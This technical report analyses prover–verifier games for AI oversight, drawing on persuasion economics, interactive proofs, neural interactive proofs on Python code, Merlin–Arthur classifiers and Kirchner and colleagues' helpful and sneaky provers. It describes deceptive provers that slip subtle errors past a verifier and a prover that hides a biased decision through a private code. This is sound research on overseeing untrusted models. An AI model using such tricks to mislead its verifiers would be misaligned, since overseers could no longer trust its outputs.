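The prosecutor cannot get more than 60 convictions in 100 cases. The judge's belief that a defendant is guilty must average 0.3 across the cases, and she convicts only when it is 0.5 or more, so she can convict in at most 0.3/0.5 of them. If wrong convictions troubled her nine times as much as wrong acquittals, she would need a belief of 0.9, and the limit would fall to 33 convictions, of which only about 3 would be wrong.

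The scheme also depends on the prosecutor knowing the share of guilty defendants. If it were 25 per cent and he used the same investigation, "guilty" reports would cover 25 guilty people and about 32 innocent ones out of every 100 defendants. A judge who knew the true share would put the probability of guilt after such a report at 0.44 and acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior probability of guilt and faces an experienced judge.

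In the terms of a prover–verifier game, this judge has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.5. Her soundness is worse, because only the prosecutor's commitment limits him to 30 false "guilty" reports among the 70 innocent defendants. A sender free to invent the report would say "guilty" every time, and a judge who kept to her rule would convict all 70.

Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that the commitment assumption is strong, but defend it with cases such as *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the assumption by considering a central bank that issues its official report with some probability and otherwise releases whatever message the country's leader chooses. A prover network probably cannot fully commit, because anyone who can retrain it can change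 what its messages mean.

### Evidence that the speaker cannot forge

The prosecutor decides what evidence will exist. Another branch of economics studies how a listener should respond to a speaker who has a fixed stock of evidence and can withhold it but not fake it. This is closer to a prover trying to convince a verifier that can check some claims.

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who must decide whether to grant a speaker's request. The right decision depends on two facts, and the listener can check at most one. The speaker sends a message before the check. The listener often does best to choose at random which fact to check, since a speaker who knew the choice in advance could lie about the other fact. The verifier's secret coin in an interactive proof has a similar function.

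Glazer and Rubinstein's *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006) removes the check and lets the speaker choose which evidence to show. In one example there are five facts, each equally likely to support the speaker or not. The listener wants to accept if at least three support him, but the speaker has time to show only two. If the listener accepts any two supporting facts, he is wrong whenever exactly two support the speaker, which happens in 10 of the 32 possible cases. He does better to divide the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accept only if the speaker shows two supporting facts from the same group. A speaker with at least three supporting facts can always do this. A speaker with exactly two can do it in only 4 of the 32 cases, so the listener makes 4 errors, the fewest possible under any rule.

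The listener would follow this rule even without promising to. A speaker who shows a pair from different groups reveals that he has no pair from the same group and therefore has only two supporting facts, so rejecting him is the right decision.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this always holds when the number of cases is finite and the verdict is yes or no. The listener's best committed rule is also an equilibrium strategy when nobody commits. Sometimes this is true only if the speaker behaves in a particular way. For example, a television producer wants guests with strong views. Of the candidates, 20 per cent are hawks, 20 per cent are doves, 30 per cent have no views and must stay silent, and 30 per cent are pretenders who can talk like either a hawk or a dove. Her best rule is to invite anyone who expresses a view. Her only mistakes are inviting the pretenders, so her error rate is 30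 per cent. If all the pretenders talked like doves, she would want to break the rule, because most dovish speakers would be pretenders. If half talk like hawks and half like doves, 4 in 7 of the speakers in each group are genuine, and she is willing to keep the rule. The pretenders are willing to divide evenly because they are invited either way.

But the producer's game also has a worse equilibrium, in which everyone stays silent and the producer rejects everybody. She would assume that anyone who stated a view was a pretender, so nobody gains by speaking up, and her error rate is 0.4. Committing to the rule excludes this equilibrium, just as the verifier's commitment excludes the bad Nash equilibrium of the 2021 game.

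*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) extends the comparison from yes-or-no verdicts to rewards of any size. Their 2015 working paper illustrates the result with a professor negotiating a salary. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The remaining quarter have bad news and are worth 30.

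When nobody commits, professors with good news show it and earn 90. Those with bad news hide it and pass for professors without evidence, so the dean pays both groups their average value of 50. Committing to a salary scale would not help him, because professors would reveal bad news only if he paid at least as much for it as for silence, and they are worth less than the professors without evidence. The best he can do is pay both groups the same.

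The worst outcome, in which nobody shows anything and the dean ignores all evidence, is not a sequential equilibrium here, because sequential equilibrium requires sensible beliefs even after unexpected messages. Only a professor with good news can produce good news, so the dean must pay 90 for it, and a professor who has it will then show it. Message 1 in the three-message game is the same kind of evidence. A verifier that reasoned like the dean would accept it, and the prover could then cut its loss on input 1 from 0.693 to zero by sending it. Flooding the zone works only because the prover has committed to withholding the proof even when sending it would help.

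These results apply to a prover only to the extent that the verifier can check its claims. In FindThePlus, the prover can send any 32 numbers, but it cannot put a blue plus where the verifier inspects. A verifier that couldn't recognise a plus would have no evidence that the prover couldn't forge. In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2012) consider an intermediate case in which the speaker may lie but has a limited ability to invent a story that meets the listener's published conditions.

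### When the listener's commitment changes the outcome

Compared with a game in which nobody commits, the listener gains nothing from committing under the conditions that Hart and colleagues set out:

- The speaker can always reveal all its evidence, and if it can pass for someone with less evidence, it can also pass for anyone that person could pass for.
- The speaker ranks the possible responses in the same order whatever evidence it has.
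- The listener's payoff is differentiable and single-peaked: it has one best response for any belief, and a response becomes worse the further it lies from the best one on either side.
- Revealing the whole truth has a slight advantage. The speaker does so when it would gain nothing by hiding, and occasionally does so by accident.

The last condition removes bad equilibria, so the outcome without commitment is unique and equals the best outcome with commitment. Hart and colleagues show by counterexample that the equivalence can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. A yes-or-no verdict automatically satisfies the single-peak condition. So does a verifier that reports a probability and has a squared-error loss, with the peak at the probability that the message justifies.

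Commitment becomes valuable when speakers want different things. In another of Hart and colleagues' examples, half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and half have bad news and are worth 30. Those with bad news want a salary close to 50, perhaps because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, nobody reveals anything and the dean pays everyone 45, which is wrong by 15 in every case. If he commits to paying 30 for bad news and 75 for silence, the professors with bad news reveal it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. He then pays the wrong amount only to the professors with no evidence. The promise must be binding, because once a professor stays silent, the dean would rather pay 60.

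Commitment is also valuable when the listener's payoff has more than one peak. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with three possible responses, whose numbers fit a charity awarding grants. Forty per cent of applicants deserve a full grant and 60 per cent deserve half. Only those who deserve half have a document that proves what they deserve, and they can hide it. The charity scores 1 for the right grant, −1 for the wrong grant and 0 for paying nothing. Its best commitment is to pay half to anyone with the document and nothing to anyone without it, which scores 0.6 on average. Without commitment, it would want to pay the full grant to applicants with no document, so those with the document would hide it. The charity could then do no better than 0.2, which it gets by paying everyone half. The single-peak condition fails because the charity would rather give nothing than half to someone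 who deserves the full grant, even though half is closer to the right amount.

The listener also gains from moving first when the speaker would otherwise design the evidence. If the judge in the prosecutor's example commits to convicting only when the investigation leaves no doubt of guilt, the prosecutor does best with an investigation that identifies every guilty defendant with certainty. He then gets 30 convictions per 100 cases, all of them correct. Without a binding commitment, the judge would also convict on a belief of 0.6, and the prosecutor would take advantage of that. The judge gets 30 more verdicts right per 100 cases by moving first.

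## Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier that moves first can commit only to a rule it can follow. The 2021 theorem assumes that at least one such rule is perfect, and Kirchner and colleagues likewise set the verifier's loss to zero at their game's equilibrium. Trained networks make mistakes, so this assumption will rarely hold. The classical theory of interactive proofs doesn't require it. That theory allows verifiers a small probability of error, which lets them check claims that no error-free verifier is known to handle.

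### What an error-free verifier can check

Suppose a verifier never accepts a no-instance, whatever the prover sends and however the verifier's coins fall. When it accepts a yes-instance, the messages and coin tosses form a transcript that anyone can check by replaying the verifier's side. No-instances have no accepting transcript, so the transcript is a certificate. The problem therefore belongs to NP, and the verifier gains nothing by asking questions. The 2021 theorem requires a soundness error of zero, which is why Hammond and Adam-Day consider it severely limited.

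A deterministic verifier is in the same position. The prover can work out all the verifier's questions in advance and send the answers in one message. On any no-instance, a fixed message either always fools the verifier or never does, so the soundness error is 0 or 1, and only a verifier with error 0 is useful.

Comparing graphs shows what coins and a tolerance for error can add. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs have the same structure if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs have the same structure by stating the renaming, but nobody knows a short certificate of difference that works for every pair that differs. The verifier can instead test whether they differ by secretly picking one of the two graphs at random, shuffling the names of its points and asking the prover which graph it started from. If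 the structures differ, a powerful prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no information about which graph was picked, so the prover can only guess and is right half of the time. The completeness error is therefore 0 and the soundness error is 1/2.

Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs of this kind exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One such problem is deciding which player wins certain board games under perfect play. A winning strategy needs a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent might try, so it can be far too long to write down. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

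That gain depends on the verifier asking questions as well as flipping coins. In the 2021 game, the prover sends one message and receives none. If the verifier can flip coins and sometimes err, one-message proofs cover the class MA, which many theorists expect to equal NP. Allowing verifier errors makes the 2021 game more realistic, but it probably adds little to what the game can check unless the verifier can also ask questions.

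### Valid protocols and repetition

A protocol is valid if its completeness error ε_c and its soundness error ε_s add up to less than 1. Both are worst-case errors, so a rare instance counts as much as a common one.

Repetition can shrink a verifier's error even when it is 1/2 or more. Suppose a protocol always accepts yes-instances and wrongly accepts no-instances with probability 5/8. The verifier can run it several times and accept only if every run accepts. Yes-instances still always pass, but a no-instance passes only if every run makes an error, which becomes less likely as the number of runs grows.

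| Independent runs | Chance of accepting a no-instance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 0.008% |

If the verifier sometimes rejects yes-instances too, requiring every run to succeed would reject too many of them, so the verifier can instead accept when the number of successes reaches a threshold. Suppose yes-instances pass a single run at least 70 per cent of the time and no-instances at most 50 per cent. A verifier that runs the protocol 100 times and accepts after 60 or more successes wrongly rejects a yes-instance at most about 1 per cent of the time and wrongly accepts a no-instance at most about 3 per cent.

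A threshold works only if there is a gap between the two pass rates. The gap is 1 − ε_c − ε_s, which is another reason to require that the errors add up to less than 1. Narrower gaps require more runs. If yes-instances pass 50.5 per cent of the time and no-instances 49.5 per cent, the verifier needs about 54,000 runs to bring both errors down to 1 per cent. The full technical definition lets the gap shrink as inputs get longer, but no faster than one divided by a polynomial in the input length, which keeps the number of runs manageable.

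Each run needs fresh randomness. In the graph protocol, a verifier that reused its first coin toss would ask the same question ten times, and a prover that guessed correctly once would pass all ten. Similarly, a verifier that picks one of several rules at random must pick again for each run. If five of eight rules accept a particular no-instance, picking again for each of ten runs gives an error of 0.9 per cent, but using one randomly chosen rule for all ten leaves it at 62.5 per cent. Repetition cannot correct the mistakes of a neural network that always gives the same verdict on the same input and message, because it has no randomness to refresh.

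### Why the 2021 equivalence breaks down

Hammond and Adam-Day claim in their Proposition 7 that the 2021 equivalence fails once verifiers can make mistakes. They say there is a game with the 2021 losses that has a valid protocol with no completeness error, but in which being a verifier-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid.

The proposition is true, but the proof in the ICLR 2025 version does not establish it. Hammond and Adam-Day's example has four inputs, 0 to 3, and the odd ones are yes-instances. In a formula, the first prover policy sends 0, 1, 0, 1 on these inputs, but in the accompanying table it sends 1, 0, 1, 0. The proof first relies on the verifier always accepting input 3 from this prover, and later relies on the verifier always rejecting it.

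The argument fails on either reading. If the table is right, the prover can send a message that every verifier rule accepts on both no-instances, so the game has no valid protocol. If the formula is right, the paper's valid pair is not an equilibrium, which proves half of the proposition. But the game's actual equilibrium then has errors of 0 and 1/2, so it is valid, and the other half of the proposition fails.

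The following replacement is original to this report. In it, the verifier has three rules, all of which ignore what the prover sends.

| Input | Frequency | Correct verdict | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 30% | Accept | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| P2 | 5% | Accept | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| N1 | 30% | Reject | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| N2 | 30% | Reject | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
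| N3 | 5% | Reject | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

An even mixture of A and B always accepts P1 and P2, always rejects N3, and accepts N1 and N2 half of the time. Its error is 0 on the P inputs and at most 1/2 on the N inputs, so it is valid. Repeating the check with fresh draws reduces the second error. After ten draws, the chance that N1 passes every time is 1 in 1,024.

The 2021 verifier would not choose this mixture, because it minimises its average log loss. N1 and N2 are equally common, so the best mixture gives A and B equal weight. Let c be the weight on rule C. The verifier is then right with probability (1 + c)/2 on N1 and N2, and with probability 1 − c on P2 and N3. Its average loss is

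−0.6 ln((1 + c)/2) − 0.1 ln(1 − c).

The minimum lies where 0.6/(1 + c) = 0.1/(1 − c), which gives c = 5/7. Rules A and B each get a weight of 1/7.

| | Half A, half B | 1/7 A, 1/7 B, 5/7 C |
|---|---|---|
| Error on P1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error on P2 | 0 | 5/7 |
| Error on N1 and on N2 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| Error on N3 | 0 | 5/7 |
| Average error | 30% | 15.7% |
| Average log loss | 0.416 | 0.218 |
| Completeness error plus soundness error | 0.5 | 1.43 |

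The prover cannot affect any of this, so each of its policies is a best response and the rule for ties makes no difference. The verifier's mixture in the last column is therefore the only one it can use in equilibrium, and it is invalid, so equilibrium is not sufficient for validity. Equilibrium is not necessary either, because the even mixture of A and B is valid but not an equilibrium. Anil and colleagues also give the verifier the constant rules "always accept" and "always reject", but these change nothing here because the verifier would give them no weight.

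The verifier's choice is good by the usual standard of machine learning, because it roughly halves the average error. But the verifier now accepts N3 more often than P2, so no threshold can separate them. Repetition increases the error on both inputs, and a majority vote over eleven runs gets each one wrong about 94 per cent of the time.

The problem arises because P2 and N3 are so rare. If the other three inputs remain equally common, the equilibrium changes with the frequencies of P2 and N3 as follows.

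| Frequency of P2 and of N3 | Weight on rule C | Sum of the two errors | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.43 | No |
| 1% | 0.94 | 1.88 | No |

The protocol becomes invalid once N1 and N2 are each at least three times as common as N3. Removing the logarithm would not fix this, because a verifier that minimised its average error rate instead would use rule C alone and get P2 and N3 wrong every time. If a perfect rule were available, the verifier would not have to choose between being right on common inputs and being right on rare ones.

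### Losses that ignore frequency

Hammond and Adam-Day repair the game by replacing averages with worst cases. Let E_yes be the verifier's highest probability of error on any yes-instance, and E_no its highest on any no-instance, given the strategies that the two players are using. The losses in their game, which they call "nip" for neural interactive proof, are:

- verifier's loss = E_yes + E_no
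- prover's loss = E_yes − E_no

The prover is still rewarded for getting the verifier to accept every instance, so it gains when the verifier makes fewer mistakes on yes-instances and more on no-instances. The new game also allows several rounds of messages, so the verifier can query the prover, which extends the class of problems the game can handle in theory from NP to PSPACE.

In the replacement example, the verifier's loss is now 1/2 for the even mixture of A and B and 10/7 for the mixture it chose before. Moving any weight c from A and B to C raises E_yes by c and lowers E_no by at most c/2, so the verifier has no reason to use rule C.

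Unlike the average log loss, the new losses also give the prover a reason to prove when the verifier is perfectly certain. In the three-message game, against the verifier that accepts only message 1, the prover's loss is now 0 if it proves and 1 if it does not.

For exact equilibria, a short argument shows why the repair works. A prover that can choose its behaviour separately for each input can minimise E_yes and maximise E_no at the same time. When the prover plays a best response, the verifier's loss is therefore its completeness error with the most helpful prover plus its soundness error against all provers. A verifier that leads picks the rule with the lowest total. If any valid protocol exists, this lowest total is below 1, so the equilibrium is valid.

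A valid protocol need not be an exact equilibrium. For example, a protocol with errors of 0 and 1/2 is valid, but if a perfect rule is also available, the verifier can lower its loss by committing to that rule instead. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore state their Theorem 8 for approximate equilibria, in which each player's loss is within some tolerance of its best. By this theorem, if the problem has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of the new game.

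The tolerances that "approximate" allows here can be very large. The prover's tolerance is 1 minus the verifier's lowest loss in any valid protocol. If that loss is 0.1, the prover may be almost 0.9 away from its best response, on a scale from −1 to 1. The verifier's tolerance is 1 minus the lowest loss it can guarantee against provers that stay within their own tolerance. The definitions place the cut-off where the verifier's loss reaches 1, which is the boundary of validity.

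In the three-message game, for example, suppose the verifier accepts only message 1 and the prover sends it just 1 per cent of the time when the input is 1. The errors are 0.99 and 0, so the pair is valid, and by the theorem it counts as an equilibrium. The pair has some use, because a verifier that ran it 500 times and accepted after any success would wrongly reject less than 1 per cent of the time. But if training stopped there, the prover would have learned almost nothing.

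The claim that every valid protocol is an approximate equilibrium is also less secure than its converse, because the printed proof covers the prover's tolerance but not the verifier's. This gap matters in the three-message game, where a perfect pair exists and the prover's tolerance is therefore 1. The prover can then withhold nearly all its proofs, which raises the verifier's loss to 1, or arbitrarily close to it, whatever rule the verifier commits to. The verifier's tolerance is therefore zero. Taken literally, the definition admits either every verifier rule or none, depending on whether a player exactly at its tolerance qualifies. This calculation, like the argument for exact equilibria, is independent of the paper. The more useful direction, from an exact equilibrium to a valid protocol, holds firmly.

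### Finding the worst case

A training set shows how often a verifier errs on typical inputs, but the new losses depend on the worst input. Hammond and Adam-Day consider two ways to address this mismatch.

One option is to keep minimising the average error and hope that the worst-case error falls too. The authors prove that this works, to within a stated margin, if the problem has two properties. First, with enough samples, the worst error in the data must come close to the worst error anywhere. Second, the strategy with the lowest average error on the data must have a worst error on that data close to the lowest any strategy could achieve. A problem can have the first property if, for instance, similar inputs always produce similar errors and the samples reach every region of the input space. The authors present the result only as a rough indication of when averages are enough, and they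 call worst-case optimisation inherently intractable for extremely complex real-world problems.

The replacement example has the first property but not the second. A sample of 100 inputs would contain both P2 and N3 about 99 per cent of the time, so it could give a verifier the correct verdict on all five inputs. Minimising the average error would still lead the verifier to rule C, which is always wrong on two of them, although an equal mixture of all three rules has an error of at most 1/3 on every input. More data would not help, because the verifier already has all the information and the problem is that it minimises the average error.

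The other approach adds a third player, an adversary that picks one yes-instance and one no-instance to make the verifier's errors on them as large as possible. The prover's and verifier's losses keep the same form, with the errors on these two instances in place of E_yes and E_no. The verifier commits first, then the prover, and the adversary responds to both.

Because the adversary moves last, it always picks the verifier's worst yes-instance and worst no-instance, so the other two players have the same losses as in the two-player game. If the verifier used the mixture that puts probability 5/7 on rule C, the adversary would pick P2 and N3, and the verifier's loss would be 10/7. If the verifier mixed A and B evenly, the adversary's best choice would be N1 or N2 with either yes-instance, and the loss would be 1/2. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the approximate equilibria of the two games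 correspond.

The prover takes the problem as given and looks for a persuasive message, while the adversary looks for problems on which the verifier does badly. The adversary must therefore be able to produce any possible input, together with its correct label. This is easy for grids of coloured cells, but for computer programs the adversary would have to write code that misleads the verifier, and someone would have to know whether the code works. The paper acknowledges that this kind of access may not always be available.

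### The old and new games on computer programs

Hammond and Adam-Day compared several games on the task of deciding whether a Python program meets a written specification. For each of 4,877 problems from APPS, a collection of coding challenges, they paired a correct human solution with a faulty copy. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini inserted the bugs, and the researchers kept a faulty copy only if it was valid Python and failed at least one test. The bugs were subtle, with a median edit distance of seven characters. GPT-4o-mini was also the verifier, and the larger GPT-4o was the prover.

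In the 2021 game, the prover sent one message and the verifier decided, whereas in the new game the verifier first asked a series of questions. Another variant used two provers that could not talk to each other during the questioning, which let the verifier cross-examine them. The researchers trained the models for eight rounds, each time fine-tuning them from scratch on the conversations that earned a reward. They then tested the models on problems held back from training.

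Every game modestly improved on a verifier trained alone. The question-and-answer game and its two-prover variant did best, raising accuracy by around 11 per cent and beating the 2021 game. To estimate worst-case performance, the researchers sampled ten conversations about each test program and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong all ten times. The two-prover variant had the fewest such programs.

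The result favours the new game but provides little evidence about worst-case losses. The training rewarded a verifier for correct verdicts on ordinary samples, without an adversary to pick hard programs, so the main difference between the games was that the verifier could ask questions in the new one. A smaller experiment on comparing graphs also suggests that asking questions helps. The verifier learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly when it could question a single prover, while the 2021 game brought no improvement. The authors attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple solution that requires the verifier to send a message.

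The training method also affected the comparison on programs. Verifiers working alone, or judging a debate between two provers with opposite aims, rejected too many programs. In a debate, the prover arguing for rejection has to point to only one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. Training made the bias worse because it kept only the conversations that ended in a correct verdict, and few of those were acceptances. The researchers then replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in 80 per cent of the training conversations, and later reduced that share to zero. The lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the games changed little, so the advantage of having a prover shrank. Worst-case performance improved in every game, especially in debate.

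## Rewards for helpful and sneaky provers

The yes-or-no games described so far do not suit problems with open answers. In one problem from Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs 50 dollars and covers 400 square feet. The prover has to work out how much each flatmate will pay. It has no "yes" to argue for, so it writes out a solution, and the verifier judges whether the solution is correct.

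The new question removes the incentive that made the 2021 prover an attacker. A mathematics problem always has both correct and incorrect solutions, so a capable prover rewarded only for acceptance could always submit correct ones. A verifier that accepted everything would make no mistakes with this prover, but a prover that submitted incorrect solutions could fool it.

The designers therefore have to assign each prover a role. A helpful prover earns its reward by convincing the verifier of correct solutions, and a sneaky prover by convincing it of incorrect ones. In an otherwise sound solution to the paint problem, a sneaky prover late in training divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. It rounded up to four gallons instead of three and concluded that each flatmate would pay 100 dollars instead of 75.

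### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier game for classifying images that also has two provers. The verifier, Arthur, has to name an image's class from a few pixels alone, without knowing which prover selected them. The cooperative prover, Merlin, tries to get Arthur to name the correct class, and the adversary, Morgana, tries to get him to name a wrong one. The aim is a classifier whose selected pixels actually explain its decisions.

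Arthur may also answer "Don't know!". In the 2021 game, the verifier could answer "no" when a proof failed, but here every class needs its own proof. If all pictures of boats and islands contain some sky, Morgana can always send a patch of sky, so Arthur needs a safe reply. "Don't know!" counts as a success against Morgana and a failure with Merlin. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which extends the framework to concept encodings of the input, keeps this option.

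Arthur's loss on an image has two parts:

- Merlin part = −log(probability of the correct class)
- Morgana part = −log(probability of the correct class + probability of "Don't know!")

The total is (1 − γ) times the Merlin part plus γ times the Morgana part, where γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. A higher γ makes Arthur more cautious.

The weight determines whether a private code can survive. Suppose every picture contains both sea and sky, and Merlin sends sea for boats and sky for islands. Morgana can do the opposite and send sea from the islands. If boats and islands are equally common and Arthur answers "boat" to sea with probability a, the loss on sea patches is

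−(1 − γ) ln a − γ ln(1 − a),

which is lowest at a = 1 − γ. (This calculation is not in the paper.) With γ = 0, Arthur follows the code with complete confidence. With γ = 0.67, Arthur gives the correct class a probability of only 0.33 when Merlin uses the code. Merlin then does better to send part of the boat itself, which Morgana cannot find in a picture of an island. Wäldchen and colleagues chose values of γ above 0.5 in their experiments.

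They also tested whether Merlin could hide a biased decision. Using census records, they trained Arthur to accept only men and let Merlin reveal one feature of each person, with a penalty for revealing sex. With γ = 0, Merlin avoided the penalty by showing education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to read these as signs of sex. With γ = 0.67, Merlin revealed sex despite the same penalty. When the researchers raised the penalty, Merlin hid sex again, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 0.45, so the discrimination stopped. The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the records because both correlate strongly with sex, and Merlin could use them to communicate it if they were included.

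The selected features can be uninformative even when error rates are low. In one of the paper's examples, the first class has six pictures, each of a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The second class has six pictures of one fruit each and one picture of all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This fails only on the two pictures of six objects, so Arthur's error is 1/7 with Merlin and 1/7 against Morgana. But each fish appears once in each class, so seeing a particular fish gives no information about the class.

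The paper's guarantee includes a factor for this kind of imbalance, and in the example that factor is 6. Given both error rates and a Morgana who searches as well as Merlin does, the guarantee is that a feature indicates the correct class at least 36 per cent of the time on average. The true figure is 50 per cent. With a factor of 1, the same formula would give a minimum of 71 per cent, which is false here. Nobody can yet calculate the factor for a realistic dataset, so the researchers assume that it is small.

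### The helpful and sneaky game

Arthur still classifies the input, whereas the verifier of Kirchner and colleagues judges a solution. One language model plays both provers, with its role set in the prompt. In the sneaky role, it is instructed to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The verifier sees the problem and the solution but not the role.

Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1, and let c be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not. A solution is *role-aligned* if it is correct and comes from the helpful prover, or incorrect and comes from the sneaky one. Let q be 1 for a role-aligned solution and 0 for any other. The two players' aims are then:

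- verifier's loss = ½ (average of l(v, c) over helpful solutions) + ½ (average of l(v, c) over sneaky solutions)
- prover's reward = ½ (average of r(v, q) over helpful solutions) + ½ (average of r(v, q) over sneaky solutions)

The function l is zero when the score equals c and positive otherwise, as log loss is. The function r can be any reward that meets two conditions:

- *Alignment condition:* r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂. Any role-aligned solution earns more than any misaligned one.
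- *Persuasion condition:* r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among role-aligned solutions, the more convincing one earns more.

One reward that meets both conditions is q(1 + v). It gives a sneaky prover nothing for a correct solution, 1 for a blunder that the verifier scores 0, and 1.8 for a subtle error that the verifier scores 0.8. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* imposes the same conditions on its translator's reward.

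### The theorem and its proof

Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium with some sneaky prover. Here, "complete and sound" means that the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier scores them 1, and that it scores every incorrect solution 0.

The result needs several premises:

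- The provers can produce any solution to any problem, and can choose a solution for each problem separately.
- Each problem has a known correct answer, at least one correct solution and at least one incorrect solution.
- Every problem has a positive probability of coming up.
- The verifier can reach zero loss. The printed proof takes this for granted.

Suppose a pair is complete and sound. Let the sneaky prover submit any incorrect solution to each problem.

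1. The helpful prover earns r(1, 1), the highest reward there is, so it has no reason to change.
2. The sneaky prover earns r(0, 1). Any other incorrect solution would also score 0 and earn the same, and by the alignment condition a correct one would earn less.
3. The verifier is right about every solution it receives. Its loss is zero and cannot fall further, so the three strategies are in equilibrium.

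For the converse, start from an equilibrium. The verifier leads and can reach zero loss, so its loss must be zero.

1. If the helpful prover submitted an incorrect solution to some problem, it could switch to a correct one and earn more, by the alignment condition. It therefore always submits correct solutions.
2. The verifier must give all these solutions a score of 1, since any lower score would add to its loss. The pair is therefore complete.
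3. Now suppose that some incorrect solution scores above 0. If the sneaky prover is currently submitting a different incorrect solution to that problem, that solution must score 0, because the verifier has zero loss. Switching to the higher-scoring one would earn more, by the persuasion condition.
4. If the sneaky prover is instead submitting a correct solution, switching to the incorrect one would earn more, by the alignment condition. Either way the strategies were not in equilibrium, so no such solution exists and the verifier is sound.

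The zero-loss premise holds if some rule available to the verifier recognises at least one correct solution to each problem and rejects all incorrect ones, even if it misses other correct solutions. The helpful prover's best response to that rule is a solution the verifier recognises, and the sneaky prover can find nothing that scores above 0. This argument goes beyond the paper's proof and, unlike the 2021 theorem, holds no matter how the provers break ties.

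The other premises are harder to satisfy. Real language models cannot produce every possible solution, and a helpful prover that cannot solve a problem cannot make the pair complete. In the experiments, a program also checked only the last line of each solution against the known answer, so a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as correct. A verifier that is sound in the theorem's sense could accept such a solution.

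### What each condition prevents

If the reward is the verifier's score alone, r(v, q) = v, the alignment condition fails. Suppose the verifier gives every correct solution a score of 1 and every incorrect one a score of 0.9. Both provers then submit correct solutions, because those score highest, and the verifier's loss is zero. The three are in equilibrium. Neither prover gains by submitting an incorrect solution, so the high score for incorrect solutions never adds to the verifier's loss.

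If the reward depends on alignment alone, r(v, q) = q, it breaks the persuasion condition. The sneaky prover earns 1 for any incorrect solution and has no reason to make it convincing. It might always answer "minus seven". The verifier could reject that answer, accept every subtle mistake and still have zero loss.

The alignment condition also has to be strict. Kirchner and colleagues give v(2q − 1) as a reward that meets the condition. This reward is v for a role-aligned solution and −v for any other, so both are 0 when v is 0. Suppose the verifier gives every solution a score of 0, and both provers submit only incorrect ones. The helpful prover would gain nothing by solving the problem, and the verifier is always right. If ties are broken in the verifier's favor, this is an equilibrium, and it is as incomplete as possible. A small fixed bonus for role-aligned solutions would rule out this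 equilibrium.

### Three rewards in training

For training, Kirchner and colleagues replaced the score between 0 and 1 with an unrestricted number V. The verifier learned from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. The loss on a pair was 0.13 if the correct solution scored 2 points higher than the incorrect one, and 2.13 if it scored 2 points lower. A small penalty on large scores kept them centred near zero. In early tests, this loss led to much the same behaviour as the ordinary classification loss, and the researchers chose the pairs for engineering convenience.

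They then tried three rewards for the prover. In the first, V′ is a solution's score minus the average score of the batch of solutions the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role.

- *Signed relative convincingness* pays V′ for a role-aligned solution and −V′ for a misaligned one if V′ is above 0. Every other solution gets −1.
- *Correctness-gated convincingness* pays V for a role-aligned solution and −2 for a misaligned one.
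- *Verifier score alone* pays V, and the prover has no role. The researchers call this scheme "iterative goodharting", after the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target.

The table scores an invented batch of four solutions under each reward. Their average V is 0.3.

| Solution | V | V′ | Signed, helpful role | Signed, sneaky role | Gated, helpful role | Gated, sneaky role | Verifier score alone |
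|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, convincing | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| B: incorrect, convincing | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C: incorrect, unconvincing | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| D: correct, unconvincing | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | −2 | −0.8 |

The gated reward meets both conditions as long as every score stays above −2, as all of them did in practice. The signed reward breaks both. It breaks the alignment condition because a helpful prover earns more for B, which is wrong, than for D, which is right. It also breaks the persuasion condition, since role-aligned solutions with below-average scores all earn −1, even when some are more convincing than others. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to prioritize convincingness over role alignment. Verifier score alone meets the persuasion condition but not the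 alignment condition.

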